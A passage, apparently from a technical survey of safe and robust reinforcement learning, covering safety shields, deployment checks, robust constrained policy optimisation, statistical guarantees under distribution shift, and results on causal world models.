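where the functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained beforehand and the program refits the weights $b_i$ as the robot moves. The policy receives these weights too, so it adapts to the physics. When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the clearance each would leave. It then subtracts a margin proportional to $\Gamma_t$, an error limit that the program keeps adjusting so that about 98% of forecasts fall within it. This technique is called conformal prediction. The shield picks at random among the best actions that still have positive clearance. If there are none, it takes the least bad one.

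Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove that the long-run fraction of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted rate of forecast failures, here 2%, and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps on which the shield does not select a safe action. If it always does, the bound is 2%, which still allows 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is nearly 12%. The theorem specifies only that $\bar\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is 100%, which no policy can exceed anyway. Its value depends on whether safe actions exist. On a very slippery floor, a car may have none left by the time the shield intervenes, because the shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead.

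In the tests outside the training range, the shield worked best with a training penalty on unsafe actions. This combination balanced return and violations better than six other safe reinforcement learning methods, even though those methods received the true physical parameters. CPO kept violations low but sacrificed return. The results appear mainly as plots. Because the tests also included extra obstacles, the difficulty can't be attributed to the physics alone. The combination added between 5% and 45% to the running time, far less than in the diabetes tests.

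### Keeping an untested policy in simulation

Engineers can hold a policy back until conditions resemble those it trained on, rather than correct it while it runs. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use such a check to decide how much domain randomisation is enough. They train several critics to give similar estimates of the return on data from the current training range and different estimates on data from just outside it. A safe default controller then operates the real robot while engineers record the data. If the critics' estimates for those recordings differ too much, the new policy stays in simulation and trains on a wider range.

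A four-legged robot's policy trained with −1 to 1 kg of added mass walked stably in simulation but failed the check. After training with −3 to 3 kg, the policy passed, and the robot then carried 3 kg over concrete, carpet and terrazzo in 60-second trials without a failure. Nobody ran the rejected policy on the robot, so the trials can't show that the check prevented an accident. In simulation, Danesh and colleagues ran policies whether or not they passed the check, and greater disagreement was associated with lower returns.

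However, disagreement between critics is a sign of unfamiliar conditions, which are not necessarily harmful. Danesh and colleagues measured return and disagreement, with no cost budget. If the cautious delivery robot had trained on wet tarmac, its critics would agree about the return there, and the check would let it drive even though it breaks the budget. The check is useful for detecting when earlier safety tests may no longer apply, but somebody still has to do those tests.

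### Putting a price on harm

Shields and deployment checks deal with a policy after training. The alternative is to train it to stay within the budget in every environment of a set, such as a range of patients. With a single environment, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Here $\lambda\ge0$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. In an ordinary constrained process, strong duality justifies this under mild conditions: the best return within the limit equals the minimum over $\lambda$ of the maximum attainable $L$. At the minimising $\lambda$, the best policy within the limit therefore also maximises $L$.

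*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail in the robust version. Its example has two states, which we can picture as a machine running or resting. The machine earns 1 per step while running and nothing while resting, but it must rest enough to stay cool. (A minimum amount of rest works like a maximum cost.) At each running step it can keep running or try to rest. An attempt to rest succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and after one step of rest the machine runs again. The discount factor is 0.5.

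If the probability were known, return and discounted rest would always add up to 2, because every step is one or the other. Each unit of rest would cost one unit of return, and a price could handle that trade-off. With the probability unknown, the worst case for return is 3/4, since the machine then rests too often, while the worst case for rest is 1/4. If $v$ is the guaranteed rest, the guaranteed return is

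$$R=\frac{2-v}{1+v}.$$

This curve lies below the straight line between its two ends, so $R+\lambda v$ is largest at one of the ends, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The machine never tries to rest at one end, where $v=0$ and $R=2$, and always tries at the other, where $v=2/9$ and $R\approx1.455$.

Suppose the machine needs a guaranteed rest of 1/9. The best policy that tries to rest with a fixed probability does so on 8/17 of its running steps, which guarantees a return of 1.700. No value of the Lagrange multiplier selects this policy. Below about 2.45, the method selects a policy that never rests, and above it the machine gets twice the rest it needs, with a return of only 1.455. Exactly at that threshold, the largest value of $L$ is 1.727, which is 0.027 more than the best available return. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a required rest of 1, but that number isn't meaningful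 because no policy can guarantee a rest of more than 2/9.

Tossing a coin at the start of each episode would close the gap. If the machine always tries to rest in half the episodes and never tries in the other half, its guaranteed averages are a return of 1.727 and a rest of 1/9. So whether strong duality holds depends on the class of policies considered, and Ma and colleagues mention an earlier proof for a different class. But the coin toss meets the requirement here only on average, because the machine gets no rest in half of its episodes.

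### Improving one quantity at a time

Even where strong duality holds, an algorithm may fail to find the policy that maximises $L$. In a single environment, subtracting the weighted cost from the reward at every step leaves an ordinary problem with one reward, which algorithms that improve the policy in small steps can solve. In the robust version, the worst environment for return may differ from the worst one for cost. A policy change that raises the return in the first can raise the cost in the second, and the algorithm can get stuck at a poor policy where the two effects cancel. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues prove that this can happen with only two environments.

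Their remedy, the epigraph method, avoids adding the two quantities together. It sets a target return $y$ and looks for a policy that minimises the larger of two numbers:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max\Big\{\,y-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi;P),\ \ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_C(\pi;P)-d\,\Big\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within the budget, and the method raises $y$. Otherwise it lowers $y$. Either change halves the possible range. Each step improves whichever of the two numbers is larger, so they can't cancel each other out.

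Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues presented the epigraph method as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for robust constrained problems, but have since added an erratum stating that the main result is incorrect. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, explain why with a problem that has three states, two possible dynamics and no budget. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first raises its worst-case cost, so an algorithm that starts there and takes small steps stays nearby. The epigraph method can get stuck in the same way, because the larger of its two numbers is itself a worst case.

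They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints. Both remain NP-hard even when the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action, an assumption that makes robust problems without constraints much easier.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), proposed by Ma and colleagues, also works without a multiplier that weighs costs against return. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case return and worst-case costs. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that cost. If the costs are acceptable but the return is below the current target, it updates the policy to raise the return. If both the costs and the return are acceptable, it stores the policy and uses its return as the new target.

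After $T$ rounds, the error in the return is guaranteed to be at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ plus a remainder proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between two members of the uncertainty set. The tolerance on the budget contains the same remainder. Ma and colleagues left it out of an earlier version and added it after discussion during peer review exposed the mistake. The remainder is small when the possible environments are nearly alike, but it grows as they differ more, so the guarantee is weakest for the broad sets where designers most need one. In the machine example, $c$ is 1/2.

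Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on a grid where a robot had to reach a target while keeping its expected cost for hitting obstacles or leaving the grid below 0.2. They compared it with CRPO, the algorithm it extends and one of the eight in the diabetes tests. CRPO learned the shortest route, which is safe only if the robot never slips. RRPO learned a longer route that stays within the limit on a slippery floor. The experiment supports training to meet the limit in the worst case, but they ran no robust Lagrangian method on the grid, so it doesn't show that RRPO succeeded because it avoids Lagrange multipliers.

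## What a theory of safety, robustness and generalisation would have to prove

RRPO searches for a policy that stays within its budget in every environment in a set the designer has specified. A designer who has only a sample of environments can't guarantee this, because any sample may miss a rare environment. The most they can hope to prove is that a policy performs well and stays within its budget in nearly all environments, even if deployment differs somewhat from training.

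### The target theorem

Let the training environments be independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$. The designer chooses a required return $v$, a cost budget $d$, an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$, and a limit $\rho$ on how far the deployment distribution $\mathcal D'$ may lie from $\mathcal D$. The theorem would guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training environments, that the trained policy $\pi$ satisfies

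$$\Pr_{c\sim\mathcal D'}\big[J(\pi;c)\ge v\ \text{ and }\ J_C(\pi;c)\le d\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\mathcal D'\text{ within }\rho\text{ of }\mathcal D .$$

The new environment $c$ accounts for generalisation, the words "for every $\mathcal D'$" for robustness, and the condition on $J_C$ for safety. Both thresholds have to hold in the same environment. Separate guarantees for return and cost can be combined to show this, but their failure rates add up. If returns are too low in up to 3% of environments and costs too high in up to 3%, then up to 6% may fail. The return threshold also has to be high enough to rule out useless policies, since a delivery robot that never leaves its dock stays within any cost budget.

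Existing statistical methods provide most of what is needed to check whether a finished policy meets this standard. Finding a policy that meets it is much harder, and so is justifying a value for $\rho$.

### Bounds from a sample of environments

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training picks the best of $K$ candidate policies. The winner may owe part of its score to luck, so a bound has to hold for all $K$ at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$ no candidate's average over $n$ environments differs from its true average by more than

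$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 200 training environments and a million candidate policies, the gap is at most about 0.21 with 95% confidence. The bound would be 0.10 for a single policy fixed in advance, so choosing among a million only doubles it. But a neural network with a million 32-bit weights can take up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and keeping the bound at 0.21 would require about 250 million environments.

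Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, avoid counting policies. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designer fixes a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies before collecting any environments. Training then produces another distribution, $P$, from which the robot draws its policy. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the average cost in new environments is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

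$$C_{\text{train}}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The KL divergence replaces $\ln K$, so a huge network can have a useful guarantee if training doesn't move far from $P_0$. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that basic bounds of this kind assume bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both. Majumdar and colleagues satisfy these assumptions by treating a whole environment as one example and limiting its loss to 1.

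In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to steer between 20 to 40 cylinders using distance readings, with a cost of 1 for a collision. Training chose a distribution over 50 steering rules. At 99% confidence, the results were:

| Training environments | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed collision rate | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Estimated true rate | 8.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

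Training in more environments hardly improved the driving but made the guarantee much tighter. For a neural network that grasped objects, 2,000 training objects were enough to guarantee an average success rate of 70.6%.

Majumdar and colleagues also extend the bound to every deployment distribution within a given KL divergence of the training distribution. They trained the vehicle mostly among small obstacles and tested it among larger ones, a divergence of 0.082. With 5,000 environments, the upper bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, and the actual rate was about 8%. Unlimited data would not close that gap, because the bound must cover the worst distribution within that divergence and the test distribution was milder. A policy that collides in 5.5% of environments like those in training, as their ordinary policies did, could collide in about 17% under that worst distribution.

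### A guarantee from 300 tests

One can also leave training unchanged and test the finished policy in held-out environments. Suppose a fixed policy runs for one episode in each of 300 independent held-out environments and stays safe in all of them. If it failed 1% of the time, the probability of seeing no failures would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is therefore below 1%. Three failures would have raised the bound to about 2.6%. Small tests give much weaker guarantees. Kwon and colleagues tested each diabetes policy on nine new patients, and even with no failures the bound would have been 28%.

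Suppose the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution by a total variation distance of 0.05. The probability of failure can then rise by at most 0.05, so the bound rises from 1% to 6%. Further testing reduces only the 1% that comes from sampling. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the bound would still be 5.01%.

Failure here means one bad episode, whereas the target theorem concerns the expected return and cost in each environment, which a single episode can't establish. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) accounts for uncertainty both within each environment and across environments. The researchers run a policy many times in each sampled environment and calculate a lower bound on its expected performance there. From these bounds they derive a limit on how often performance will fall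 below a chosen threshold in a new environment. Their theorem allows for a few of these bounds being wrong.

A cruder version, which requires all the individual bounds to be right, can cover return and cost together. The return and cost of each episode are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the policy runs for 1,000 episodes in each of the 300 environments. It passes if, in every environment, its average return is at least 0.075 above $v$ and its average cost is at least 0.075 below $d$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the 600 averages overestimates return or underestimates cost by more than 0.075 is below 1%. If the policy passes, we can be 95% confident that its expected return is at least $v$ and its expected cost is at most $d$ in all but 1.1% of environments from the test distribution, or all but 6.1% for any distribution within 0.05 of it.

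This is the target theorem for a policy somebody has already found, and it requires 300,000 episodes. The margin of 0.075 would be too wide to certify a strict budget, such as one crash in 50 episodes. For events that either happen or don't, Schnitzer and colleagues use an exact binomial bound, which is much tighter. With it, 1,000 episodes without a crash would certify a crash rate of at most about 1.1% in that environment.

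Schnitzer and colleagues tested their theorem on walking robots of varying mass and size, a grid with slippery bridges, and a navigation task with varying instructions. The guarantees never exceeded the success rates estimated from ten million episodes per task family, and they came closest to those rates where the policy met the threshold in most environments. The number of tests needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment, which makes the method practical for robots. However, Schnitzer and colleagues assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and leave distribution shift to future work. They define "safety" as reaching a performance threshold, with no separate cost.

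Two other papers also work from samples. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) bounds the probability of breaking a safety constraint, and warns that an agent may encounter states in deployment that it rarely visited in training. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses demonstrations to learn conditions that a well-generalising agent should satisfy, then counts how often different agents violate them on unseen tasks. These counts can be used to rank agents, but they don't bound an agent's failure rate, because the learned conditions may be wrong.

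### How to measure the difference

The 6% bound depends on the figure of 0.05, which no test in the old environments can confirm. The choice of distance matters as well. Total variation suits a deployment in which 95% of environments are of the tested kind and the other 5% could be anything, including surfaces nobody thought of. It works badly for a small change that affects everything. If every delivered robot is slightly heavier than every tested one, the distance is 1, as it was for the heavier cart, and the bound rules nothing out. KL divergence is infinite if deployment includes any environment that had zero probability in training, so a KL limit cannot cover loose gravel for a robot whose training distribution excluded it.

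For small universal changes, the simulation lemma can extend test results to each deployment environment by pairing it with a similar tested one. The policy then has to pass its tests with a margin. With $\gamma=0.9$, costs of at most 1 per step, and dynamics that differ by 0.01, the margin is 0.83, which fits within a budget of 5 but exceeds a budget of 0.5. Budgets for serious harm are usually small, so this approach works worst for the harms that matter most.

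As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound of this kind for moving a policy from simulators to a real robot:

$$J_C(\pi;\text{real})\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J_C(\pi;\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[W(\xi,\text{real})\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a simulator with randomly drawn physics, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between its predictions and reality, averaged over the situations the policy gets into. $L_C$ measures how sharply the expected future cost changes with the robot's state. Nobody knows $W$ or $L_C$ before deployment, so SPiDR runs each action through several simulators and adds to the cost a penalty proportional to how much their predicted next states vary. The robot learns to avoid situations where these predictions differ. If some policy can meet the penalised budget, and the penalty is at least as large as the unknown term, the trained policy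 stays within the original budget in reality.

SPiDR kept two real robots within their cost budgets, which is good evidence that the penalty can work. But the theorem's second condition is hard to check, because simulators that share an omission will make similar predictions. If none of them models a loose joint, the penalty may be close to zero where the joint matters, and no reasonable multiplier would make it large enough. The theorem by As and colleagues also guarantees only the cost, not the return, so a very cautious policy would satisfy it too.

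### Finding a policy that passes

Even with a perfect test, the designer still has to find a policy that passes it. If the list of possible dynamics is finite, it is easy to evaluate a given policy by calculating its expected cost under each entry and taking the worst. But Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. At $\gamma=0.9$, where the total cost can range from 0 to 10, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a policy within 3.6 of the best.

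The usual workaround is a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the imaginary opponent may choose the dynamics separately for each state, or for each state and action. As Grand-Clément explains, this makes efficient algorithms possible, but the set ignores any connection between the dynamics in different states. Suppose a robot has to cross ten tiles, at most one of which is icy, and it slips on ice 10% of the time. Its true worst-case chance of crossing is 90%. A rectangular set that allows each tile to be icy must also allow all ten to be icy at once, which lowers the worst-case chance to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A designer who relied on that figure might reject a good route.

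Some uncertainty sets remain tractable even though they link the uncertainty in different states. In an $r$-rectangular set, every transition is a known mixture of $r$ uncertain factors, so one factor can affect many states at once. Kitamura and colleagues show that the small-step method that fails on general sets works on these if every state has some chance of being the starting state. But real uncertainty about friction or a patient's metabolism may not have this form.

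Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* that adding a cost budget can make memory necessary for the best policy, which would not otherwise need it with a rectangular set. In their example, the agent first receives either a point of reward or a safety credit at random. It then chooses which of the two to collect next, and it must end with at least one credit on average. An agent that remembers what it received can pick the other and always end with one of each. Suppose the probability of receiving the reward first may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent without memory must then choose the credit 60% of the time to meet the requirement across that range, which leaves a guaranteed average reward of only 0.8.

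Their algorithm adds the unspent budget to the state, which is all the memory the policy needs. They prove that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return and exceeds the worst-case budget by at most $\epsilon$, after a number of simulator queries proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the length of an episode. With 100 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and $\epsilon=1$, this comes to about 300 billion. Ganguly and Ghosh assume a rectangular set of known size and a simulator that can start from any state. The result doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of robust constrained problems, which Kitamura and colleagues proved for memoryless policies and any number of constraints. It covers return and cost in the worst case, as Ma and colleagues do with RRPO, but neither result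 deals with environments outside the set.

### Similar environments can still be hard

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that the search can be hard even when all the environments resemble one another. They consider environments with episodes of $H$ steps and a total return of at most 1. If rewards and dynamics differ by much less than $1/H$ at each step, the simulation lemma implies that a good policy for one environment is good for all. At differences of about $1/H$, the problem can become exponentially hard.

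The construction is a tree in which each action leads to a new branch. All the environments have the same dynamics and nearly the same rewards. An agent can quickly find an optimal path in any one environment, and one path is optimal in all of them. Yet finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of that of the best linear policy can require trying nearly every path. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about $10^{15}$ paths. The same holds when the rewards are identical and the dynamics differ slightly.

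Malik and colleagues also assume that one policy is close to optimal from every state, not just from the start. The agent can then build its policy one step at a time, by estimating the best return still attainable after each action in each sampled environment and averaging the estimates. Without this assumption the average can mislead, because an action may have a good continuation in each environment but no single continuation that is good in all of them.

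The number of samples grows only like $H^2$ at each step, but the proof requires all environments to share the same deterministic dynamics. It therefore covers changes in rewards but not in physics, and Malik and colleagues call the setting very restrictive. The negative result is also limited, because it concerns the worst case, and the experiments on hoppers and mazes show that agents often generalise with far fewer than $10^{15}$ attempts. It rules out a theorem that guarantees efficient training merely because the environments are close in the simulation lemma's sense.

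### Low regret requires causal knowledge

Knowledge of what can change may be a better condition than distance between environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe an environment by a causal model, which specifies how variables influence each other and with what probabilities. A shift is an intervention, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it. They prove that if an agent has low regret under every such shift and every random mixture of them, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances. When regret is small, the model's error is at most proportional to it, and when regret is zero, the model is exact.

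A made-up case shows how an observer can infer probabilities from decisions. A doctor can give a drug that is worth 1 to a patient with a certain disease and −1 to anyone else, while giving nothing is worth 0. The doctor learns that a fraction $q$ of the patients on a ward caught the disease there, while the rest have it with the usual probability $p$. Treating everyone is best once $q+(1-q)p$ exceeds 1/2. If a perfect doctor switches to treating everyone at $q=0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere from $q=0.31$ to $q=0.44$, and an observer who assumed the doctor was perfect would estimate $p$ at between 0.11 and 0.27.

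Interventions also reveal the direction of causation. If patients have a high temperature because the ward is overheated, a good doctor stops treating temperature as a sign of disease. To do this, the doctor must know that the disease raises the temperature and not the reverse. Ordinary records can't settle this, because disease and high temperature may occur together equally often whichever one causes the other. So without experiments or further assumptions, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts, however many records it uses.

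The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables its reward depends on, so it doesn't cover a walking robot. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for tasks with many steps: an agent with low regret on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and also allows randomised policies, although the model one can recover from them is less accurate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't meet a uniform limit on failure across all goals, but that competence at some goals certifies the corresponding parts of its model.

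A causal model would help the designer choose $\rho$ in the target theorem. The designer could state which mechanisms may change, such as the friction of the floor, and which may not, instead of guessing a distance between distributions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) takes this approach. Its agent starts with a causal model and tracks the probability of each combination of state and shift. But somebody has to supply that model, and the proof that a robust agent must have learned one doesn't show how to train such an agent.

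Causal knowledge does not make an agent safe either. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these shifts for any objective defined on the same variables. The knowledge that lets a doctor choose the best drug would also let them choose the most harmful one. An agent trained only for return could predict every collision it is about to cause and still exceed its cost budget, because $J$ does not include collisions. The causal model might still help people specify $J_C$, since several formal definitions of harm and deception require one, and Richens and Everitt argue that people could extract it from a sufficiently robust agent.
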